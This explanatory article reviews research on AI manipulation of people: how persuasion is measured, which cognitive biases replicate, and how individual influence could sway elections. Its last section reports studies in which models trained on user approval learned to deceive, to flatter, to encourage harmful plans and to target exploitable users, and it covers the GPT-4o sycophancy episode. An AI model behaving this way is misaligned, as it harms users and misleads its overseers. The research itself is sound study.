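# Human susceptibility to manipulation by AI, and how far it could steer collective decisions

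## What manipulation by AI means and how it is measured

Manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI) is influence that an AI system exerts on people's beliefs or choices by hiding its aim, deceiving them, or exploiting a weakness in their judgment. The systems involved are mostly large language models (LLMs), which developers train to produce text, and chatbots, which are LLMs that people converse with. Sometimes a fraudster, political campaign or government uses a system to manipulate people deliberately. Manipulation can also be unintended, as when a company tunes a chatbot to keep people talking and it ends up flattering them. Researchers study both kinds, and much of their work focuses on elections and public policy, where small shifts in many people's views could together have a large effect.

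In experiments so far, AI-generated text and conversation have changed people's stated views at least as well as non-expert humans have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside experiments, or that it works better there than manipulation by humans. Whether these findings conflict depends a good deal on what each study measured.

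### The worry as a chain

The worry that AI manipulation could steer collective decisions combines four claims: people have predictable weaknesses of judgment, an AI system can exploit those weaknesses, the people it influences do not notice, and it influences enough of them to change an election result, a policy or some other collective decision.

Each link needs its own evidence. Psychologists can document a cognitive bias (a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning) without studying AI, but their work doesn't establish whether a chatbot can make use of it. An experiment in which a chatbot changes opinions answers that question. If everyone was paid to sit through the conversation, however, the experiment doesn't measure how many people would do so unpaid. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) emphasize this gap in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion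 Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They draw on political scientist John Zaller's idea that a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it, and point out that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, while real campaigns spend heavily just to get people's attention. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a similar case, with exposure meaning how many people meet a persuasive message, how often and for how long.

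Unlike the other claims, the claim that people do not notice the influence does not have to be true for a collective decision to change. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue about immigration policy, it moved opinions equally far whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI. Voters could, in principle, know exactly who was lobbying them and still be swayed. Many people would object less to such open influence than to covert influence, which is why the definition of manipulation matters.

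### Persuasion, manipulation and a disputed border

Two recent papers define manipulation differently. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion and manipulation as opposites. It defines persuasion as transparent guidance through logical argument and ethical appeal, and manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of hidden objectives, often by exploiting the target's cognitive biases and emotional vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, which it defines as any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. Persuasion is manipulative when it deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, by misrepresenting information or by exploiting mental shortcuts to bypass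 a person's reasoning. The paper calls the rest rational persuasion, which works through open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly removes options, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented. It counts deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. This broader usage is more practical because an experimenter can usually tell that someone's view has changed long before establishing whether the means were fair.

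A man of 45 asks an AI assistant how to divide his pension savings between a cheap, steady fund and a riskier, more expensive one. The assistant uses rational persuasion, by anyone's definition, if it sets out each fund's fees, past returns and worst year, then recommends the steady fund and explains why. Inventing returns for the risky fund because a fund company pays for each sale would be manipulation under both definitions.

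The cases in between are harder:

- Suppose the assistant tells no lies and has no commission to earn, but its training data favoured adventurous investing. It describes the risky fund by its nine good years in ten and the steady fund by what inflation will eat away. The man has received a frame: the reference point, wording and selection of facts through which a question is presented. Nobody hid an aim or set out to subvert anything, so neither definition clearly applies, yet he may well end up in the same fund as if someone had.
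- Suppose the assistant announces that it wants him to save more, and then describes an old age spent choosing between food and heating. Its aim is in plain view, which puts it outside the covert influence that Sabour and colleagues have in mind. Appeals to fear are nonetheless among the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues count. And if the man's savings really are too small, some fear is appropriate, and a cheerful answer would leave him worse informed.

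Other researchers disagree in the same way. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in LLMs, includes covertness in its definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) instead lists features, including hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and targeting of the individual, and does not require all of them. This approach probably fits ordinary usage best, but it makes manipulation harder to count, because two studies can both report "manipulation" when the behaviours they found have no feature in common.

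Akbulut and colleagues measure process and outcome separately. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, and they hold that manipulation always causes it, even if the man in the example is manipulated into the better fund. Outcome harm occurs only if he changes his mind and the change is bad for him. Some laws focus mainly on the outcome. In a task similar to the pension case, participants divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars or pounds between a stable fund and a risky one, before and after talking to a model with a covert goal. The researchers call the resulting change "persuasive efficacy" because some of it may come from good arguments. To measure the process, they had another LLM count the manipulative cues in the model's replies, but only in conversations about public policy, the one subject on which they had checked that LLM's ratings against human ones.

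### Four ways an AI can reach people

The channels differ chiefly in what the person on the receiving end knows.

When a chatbot argues openly for a position, the person talking to it knows or can easily see that it is trying to persuade them. Most experiments on political persuasion use this set-up, often called overt persuasion. Its potential for mass influence is limited because people have to agree to the conversation.

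Slant is a consistent tilt in a system's output towards one side, whether intended or not. It can appear in a summary, a draft email or an answer to a question about taxes, so it can reach people who are using an assistant for other reasons. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan note in *Can AI persuade us?* that talking to AI systems can shift people's views even when the system isn't meant to persuade. In one experiment listed in the International AI Safety Report, people wrote about social media using slanted AI suggestions, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias.

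An AI system is less visible when it ranks or rewrites what others say, for example by choosing which posts appear at the top of a feed or condensing twenty news articles into a paragraph. Readers attribute the words to other people, which is partly correct, and may not think of the AI as a speaker. The International AI Safety Report lists the role of systems that distribute content among the subjects that need more research.

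Finally, an AI can use a hidden account to post or chat as though it were a person. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts on Reddit in an experiment they later discontinued, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines their persuasive tactics. Influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed campaigns to shift public opinion, can run many of these accounts at once. Hinds and colleagues argue that the main danger may come from the scale and coordination of AI-written messages that make a view look more popular than it is, and less from the force of any single message.

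Audience size depends on the channel, and good figures exist only for chatbots. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company put its user base at 1.2 billion people a week at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) says its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that number for ChatGPT specifically. The International AI Safety Report, published in February, gave a figure of 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. Google counts a billion users for its Gemini app and Meta more than a billion for its assistant, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that those are monthly totals, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's. The totals also shouldn't be added together, since many people use more than one chatbot. All these are the companies' own counts, and they give little more than an upper limit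 on exposure through chatbots, because they include people who only ask for something like a soup recipe.

### How an experiment measures influence

The first experiment by Chen and colleagues is a good example. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to different activities. Some watched a video unrelated to immigration. Some watched a teacher explain why undocumented students should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same proposal with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Everyone then rated three statements about immigration policy on a five-point scale, and those who came back five weeks later rated them again.

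Random assignment allows a causal conclusion. Because chance alone sorted people into groups, the groups are similar on average in age, party and prior opinion, and also in traits nobody measured. Any sizeable difference afterwards must come from the treatment. The people who watched the unrelated video are the control group. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether a change between the first and second questionnaires came from the treatment, that week's news or answering the same question twice.

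The control group's task affects the size of the measured effect. Chen and colleagues compare the chatbot with an irrelevant video. Sabour and colleagues compare manipulative assistants with a neutral one that tries to help. Akbulut and colleagues give their control group cards to flip over that already favour one side, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading. A conversation that adds little to the cards could still have a strong effect compared with no material at all.

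Several units recur in this research. A point shift is the change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, for instance, reports an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points. Where studies use different scales, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread:

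d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / SD

If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. A shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale with an SD of 1.25 is also 0.2 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD puts the average treated person above roughly 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Sabour and colleagues found differences of 0.34 to 0.68 SD in how highly people rated the options that the manipulative assistants were secretly promoting. On the same assumption, this puts the average treated person above roughly 63% to 75% of the control group.

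Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 20% of the control group sign a petition (odds of 0.25) and 33% of the treated group do (odds of about 0.5), the odds ratio is about 2, although the share of people who sign has not doubled.

Every estimate also has sampling error. Chen and colleagues estimated the chatbot's immediate effect at 0.363 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.027, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.42.

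### Why five points are not five per cent of the vote

Suppose people in a referendum vote yes if their support for the proposal is above 50 on a 0 to 100 scale, and a conversation with a chatbot raises everyone's support by 5 points. Only people who started between 45 and 50 change their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 15 still votes no, and someone who moves from 80 to 85 was already voting yes. The number of votes that change depends on how many people started just below 50.

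| Support before the conversation | Share of voters between 45 and 50 | Votes that change if a tenth of voters have the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised: 40% below 20, 40% above 80, the rest evenly between | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Even across the whole scale | 5% | 0.5% |
| Bunched around 50 (bell curve, SD of 10) | 19% | 1.9% |

The same 5 points can thus change under 2% of votes or nearly a fifth of them, and fewer if some voters never have the conversation. The popular reading is right only in the even case, and only if every voter has the conversation. Opinions may also drift back before polling day, which would reduce the effect. But each person who switches from no to yes takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between the sides changes by twice the number of switchers.

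Something like the bunched case occurred in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The average shift of 0.363 points was about 9% of the length of the scale, while the share of people who agreed with one of the three statements, about tuition fees, rose by about 13 percentage points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 9% is an average across all three statements, but they show that the proportion who change sides can exceed the average shift. Attitudes to a particular tuition rule are presumably easier to change than attitudes to a presidential candidate.

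A fair comparison between chatbots and ordinary campaigning has to test both in the same way. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and suggests that AI-driven persuasion operates on a different scale. That may be true, but the four-point figure for chatbots measures a change in support, while the advertising figure measures a change in votes.

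### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence that an AI system can change minds comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign recruited and usually paid participants to a message or conversation and then ask their views. These experiments can also establish whether participants noticed the influence. They don't measure whether people would encounter the message or conversation outside the study, and their results go out of date quickly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found newer models more persuasive than the advertisements.

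Field experiments also assign people to groups at random, but study them during their ordinary activities, where they face distractions and competing opinions. These experiments come closest to measuring what would happen in practice. They are rare, partly because it is hard to justify manipulating people who have not agreed to it.

Observational studies of campaigns and everyday chatbot use can show what propagandists attempt, how many people see the results and what users ask. They provide weak evidence about cause, because people who consult a chatbot about an election differ in many ways from people who do not. Single cases are even weaker evidence of how common something is, though one well-documented case is enough to prove that it can happen. Researchers can use theory and simulation to work out whether small effects on individuals would add up or cancel out across a population, given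 assumptions that must be checked separately.

Tests of protections measure whether a label, a warning or a change in training reduces the effect. They also provide some evidence about how the influence works. If people shift just as far when the text is labelled as AI-written, ignorance of its source does not explain the influence.

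## Why people can be steered without noticing, and why they often resist

Psychologists documented predictable errors of judgment decades before chatbots existed. Some of these findings have held up in large replications, while others have not. Other researchers argue that people are much harder to fool than these errors suggest. An AI system can exploit only real weaknesses, so it matters which findings hold.

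### Framing

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing experiment. Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

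| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% |

The programmes are identical in both versions, because saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. Yet most students given one version preferred the certain outcome, while most given the other preferred the gamble. They had little chance of noticing the influence, since each student saw only one version and every number in it was correct.

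Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording can set, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives saved or lost. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or about 8, so the certain option is better. In the other version, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of √400, or 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of about 16, so the gamble is better. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains.

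Psychologist David Mandel objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the two versions differ in meaning, and it is reasonable to answer them differently. When he added "exactly", the gap between the groups fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated his test in *Exactly* with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong framing effect.

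The effect is probably smaller than the original figures suggest. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, retested thirteen psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. For the disease problem, they found an effect of 0.60 SD, about half the original 1.13. It differed little between online and laboratory samples or between American and foreign ones.

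They also repeated a political experiment from 1941, in which 62% of Americans said that their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. The replication found an even larger gap. Two subtler effects did not replicate. Pictures containing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and a faint image of banknotes behind the questions did not make them more supportive of the existing social system. The wording of a question seems to matter much more than background hints.

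### Anchors and the status quo

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, according to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*. An anchor can also come from someone's own arithmetic. People who had a few seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median answer of 512.

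Anchoring has replicated very well. Klein and colleagues found effects of 1.17 to 2.42 SD on four estimates, including the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, finds an average effect of about 0.8 SD. It finds smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is random or when people have an incentive to be accurate.

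That casts some doubt on the wheel experiment and makes anchoring look less foolish. It is reasonable to move some way towards a number if its source may be well informed. AI is still a concern, because a chatbot's estimate of what a policy will cost looks informative even when it has no factual basis.

People also tend to keep existing arrangements. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found this in a series of experiments and in the health plans and retirement programmes that faculty members chose for themselves. In one scenario, about how a commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways, more people favoured a given split when told it was the current one. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found strong support for the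 bias in all but one, a choice of car colour.

Effects of this kind can be much smaller in practice than in published studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published trials of nudges with trials run by two American units that design nudges for government agencies. The published trials changed people's behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' trials changed it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to journals favouring striking results.

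### The same biases in conversation with a chatbot

The classic experiments used questionnaires, and a conversation might weaken or strengthen the biases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a chatbot gave each of 1,648 people one of six standard problems. Of these, 548 people received a framing problem and 1,100 received a status quo problem.

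Some participants first answered easy yes-or-no questions, for example about their taste in music. Others had to compare musicians whose fees and number of shows the chatbot described only by reference to earlier musicians, and to memorise the fourth musician's details. The second group rated their conversation as much more mentally demanding than the first group did, by roughly 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations.

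The table gives the size of each bias as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. The difference between 50% and 60% is an h of about 0.2, and the difference in the original disease problem is an h of about 1.05. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Problem | After the easy conversation | After the demanding conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: rescue from a tunnel, in lives saved or lost | 0.21 | 0.73* |
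| Framing: distance to a restaurant, in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Framing: car or public transport, with or without a note on emissions | 0.23 | 0.57* |
| Status quo: road-safety budget | 0.78* | 0.79* |
| Status quo: inherited investment | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Status quo: teaching job | 0.46* | 0.58* |

People favoured the status quo in two of the three problems, regardless of the earlier conversation. Framing had a significant effect in two of three problems, but only after the demanding conversation. The paper's abstract states more generally that mental load increased "the effect of the biases", but the status quo results show no such increase.

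Even the increase for framing is uncertain. The framing groups had about 45 people each, and the published confidence intervals are only about half as wide as they should be for groups of that size. Some also conflict with the paper's significance tests. With correct intervals, the difference between the easy and demanding conversations is not statistically significant for either the tunnel or the transport problem. Tiring conversations may well make people more susceptible to framing, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

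The chatbot only passed on wording that the researchers had written and was not trying to persuade anyone. The experiment therefore shows that familiar biases can still occur in conversation, but it doesn't measure how well a chatbot could exploit them.

Pilli and Nallur also tested whether LLMs could predict people's choices, which might help a manipulator choose whom to target and when. Given the earlier conversation and some demographic details, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted between 48% and 76% of choices correctly, depending on the problem. Random guessing between two options would get about half right. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced participants' replies with random text, so the predictions evidently depended little on what any particular person had said. The results are therefore weak evidence that a model can detect an individual's susceptibility.

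### Repetition, automated advice and the number of arguments

Claims feel more true when they are repeated. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated this in 1977, when students rated the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Their ratings rose for repeated statements and stayed about the same for new ones. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues puts the effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Knowing the correct answer does not reliably protect people, and some of the effect remains after a month.

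However, repetition does much less to make wildly implausible claims believable, and too much of it can make people suspicious. Riesthuis and Woods (2023) found no effect for statements of social and political opinion. A network of AI-run accounts might therefore have more success repeating a false crime figure than repeating that a government is too soft on crime.

Deference to automated advice is less consistent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong instructions even though their other instruments contradicted it. In a 2012 review of such errors, Goddard and colleagues estimated that incorrect advice from medical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

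Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often stopped using it, even when it remained more accurate than they were. People's deference to a system seems to depend on whether they can see its errors. A pilot can check an automated system against other instruments, but someone who asks a chatbot about trade policy may never find out that the answer was wrong.

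People may also judge a case by how many arguments it contains. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a compulsory final examination. Students who believed the examination would not begin for ten years agreed more when they saw nine arguments, even weak ones. Those who expected to sit it themselves judged the arguments more by their quality, and extra weak ones didn't persuade them. No one has tested this effect on the scale of the study by Klein and colleagues, so its exact size is uncertain. It matters for AI because a chatbot can produce claims at almost no cost, and experimenters now measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation.

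### Answering an easier question

Some of these effects are forms of oversimplification. A person faces a difficult question, answers an easier one, and forgets what the easier one left out. For example, they ask whether a case has many arguments instead of whether it is strong.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* describes how people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it, which makes objects look too distant in haze and too close on a clear day. Such shortcuts survive because they save effort and are usually right. A voter who trusts a party's judgment may likewise do quite well by following its recommendations. The risk is that someone else can supply the cue a shortcut relies on. Klein and colleagues found that people agreed more with a quotation when it was attributed to George Washington than when it was attributed to Osama bin Laden.

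Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows people splitting a problem into simpler parts. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- Choose between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. Of the participants, 84% took the certain gain.
- Choose between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Here 87% took the gamble.

Each of these choices is defensible on its own, and 73% of participants made both. Together they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options that most people rejected together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all chose the better pair.

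Voters regularly face problems of this kind. A tax cut and a spending increase can each look attractive in its own referendum, but few people would vote for the deficit they would create together.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, including a category for all other problems, and asked how often each was to blame. Some people received a diagram that left out several major causes. The share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen enough to cover the missing causes, but it rose only slightly. Even experienced mechanics made this mistake. People who read an AI summary that lists four consequences of a tax and omits a fifth could similarly underestimate what is missing, since nothing on the page marks the omission.

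### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

Economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that even people who reason perfectly can be steered.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without further evidence the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants.

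The prosecutor has to report the result of an investigation honestly but can choose what kind of investigation to hold, for example by deciding which tests to order. The best choice for the prosecutor is a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three-sevenths of the innocent ones. For every 100 defendants:

| | Test incriminates | Test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
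| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the test incriminates a defendant, the judge applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(guilty | incriminating result) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That just reaches the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, twice the share who are guilty. The prosecutor hasn't lied or concealed a result, and the judge knows exactly how the test works. The judge would do no better by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone, since either way 70 out of 100 verdicts are right.

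The prosecutor's influence is limited because the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over the possible test results, must equal the original 30%. Here, 60% of cases end at a belief of 50% and the rest at zero, which averages to 30%. Because a conviction requires a belief of at least 50%, the conviction rate cannot exceed 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. A judge who demanded 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that, under certain conditions, adding rival persuaders makes the audience better informed.

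An AI system that selects true facts is in a similar position to the prosecutor, but its audience is usually worse placed than the judge, because few people know how a chatbot selected the facts in an answer. If the judge wrongly believed that the test never incriminated innocent people, the prosecutor could win every case by using a test that incriminated everybody.

### The case that people resist

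In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue on evolutionary grounds that communication could not have lasted if listeners had been gullible. Speakers would have exploited them, and listeners would eventually have stopped paying attention because it harmed them. Since people still listen to one another, they must have ways of filtering out much of what would harm them.

According to the theory, people check whether a speaker is competent and means them well, and whether the claim fits what they already know. This checking is mostly effortless and begins early. Children of three or four already prefer to learn from people who have been right before. People can be vigilant and still trust others, because being able to detect unreliable speakers makes it safer to believe the rest.

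Hugo Mercier, a co-author of that paper, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people usually err by believing too little. In experiments on advice, people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate on average. He also argues that false beliefs spread mainly when they fit people's existing views and carry little risk to accept. Many people will repeat a rumour about a politician without acting as if it were true.

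Propaganda seems to follow this pattern. Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio increased antisemitic acts mainly in places with a history of antisemitism, and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

The most direct evidence about elections comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), which combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones on methods such as door-to-door canvassing, phone calls and mail. The best estimate of the effect of these methods on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. By the time campaigns contact them, most voters know each candidate's party and have heard a great deal, so one more message adds little.

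They did find that campaigns had some effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels give voters less guidance. Early contact could change voting intentions, but the change faded before election day. Campaigns also did better when they spent heavily on identifying persuadable voters and the opponent held unusually unpopular positions.

Conversation can be more powerful on other subjects. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This exception is a reason to doubt that chatbots will be weak just because campaign leaflets are.

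Another objection is that vigilance evolved among people who knew one another. A chatbot writes fluently and knowledgeably on almost any subject, so it seems competent even when it is wrong. Mercier would reply that people tend to ignore sources they have no good reason to trust. That may be true of a stranger's account on social media, but it is less convincing for an assistant that has earned some trust by helping someone with many harmless tasks.

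Vigilance also protects people less against framing and selection than against lies. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both true, and so is every test result in the prosecutor's case. People could be quite good at rejecting falsehoods and still be easy to steer with accurate statements.

### What the two sides predict about AI

Neither side has a single agreed theory of AI persuasion, but their arguments lead to different expectations.

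| What researchers can test | If AI can readily exploit biases | If vigilance usually protects people |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chatbot persuasive | Wording, emotional tactics and the number of claims, even weak ones | Relevant information and good arguments |
| Telling people about the AI and its aim | Has little effect, because people can't correct for an influence they don't feel | Reduces persuasion, because people discount the source |
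| False claims | Work about as well as true ones | Fail when people know the subject or would suffer from being wrong |
| Choice between well-known candidates | Shifts noticeably | Hardly shifts, especially near election day |
| Repeated contact | Strengthens the effect | Weakens it as people discover errors or a hidden agenda |

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model complicates the first row. If chatbots persuade mostly with information, that is consistent with people being vigilant, but the chatbots may still select the information in a misleading way.

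The judge's beliefs move towards the truth on average, even though the prosecutor is biased. The average belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50% for guilty defendants and falls to about 21% for innocent ones. Experimenters can test whether people allow enough for how a chatbot chooses its facts by having chatbots argue opposite sides of the same factual question. If one group moves towards a claim and another moves away from it, depending only on which side their chatbot took, at least one group has moved away from the truth, so it has not allowed enough for the chatbot's choice of facts. Changes in political opinion are harder to interpret because they depend on values as well as facts, and each chatbot may have drawn attention to something people care about.

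## How influence on individuals could become influence on collective decisions

If a chatbot changes a thousand people's minds, half in one direction and half in the other, a vote among them will come out about the same. To change the result, it has to push many people the same way or influence the few people who decide. A chatbot could push people the same way because a user with an agenda directs it to, because its developer biased it, or because its training rewarded influence that nobody asked for.

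### Who or what does the steering

A party, lobby group or government can instruct a model to argue its case or run hundreds of social media accounts. Safeguards do not reliably prevent this. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that leading models attempt persuasion even on dangerous subjects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes researchers who compared AI with expert human persuaders and concluded that the open question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's ability to persuade. But these users still have to find an audience, and their opponents can usually use a similar model.

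AI developers already have an audience in their users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, cites a test of 19 models from several developers, which found that the models systematically reflected their makers' ideology. An owner might want such a tilt, or a government might demand it, but it can also come from routine staffing decisions. Of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 89% had a university education and nearly half were between 25 and 34. The views that such a group finds sensible can become the default for everyone who uses the model.

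Outsiders can also try to bias a model without its developer's knowledge. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training LLMs.

### How training for approval can produce manipulation

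Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain how this can create an incentive to manipulate, even if no one intends it. They say that an incentive for some behaviour exists when that behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. The argument has four steps:

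1. The developer wants helpful replies but can't measure helpfulness directly, so it rewards approval, such as a thumbs-up.
2. A reply can win approval by helping the user. It can also win approval by flattering them, confirming what they believe or concealing a mistake.
3. Training reinforces whatever won approval, by either route.
4. Wherever influencing people is easier than helping them, training tends to favour influence.

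A model may never act on such an incentive, either because it lacks the ability or the training data, or because training settles on some other strategy. Carroll and colleagues also expect the incentive to grow when training rewards results over many exchanges, since some kinds of influence, such as getting someone hooked, take time.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the argument on simulated users. They took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, had other LLMs play the users and rate the conversations, and retrained the model on those ratings over several rounds. It learned something different in each of four settings:

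- Some users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- Some wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- Some were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
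- Some asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the first setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice. Training on approval rewards a model for finding the people it can exploit. If 2 users in 100 approve of encouragement and 98 approve of honest advice, a model that treats everyone alike can please at most 98, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100.

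Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, making it look safer than it was. Having another LLM remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

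The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had designed them to. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues argue that training could have this effect even if only a small minority of users gave such feedback.

A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users or flatter them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

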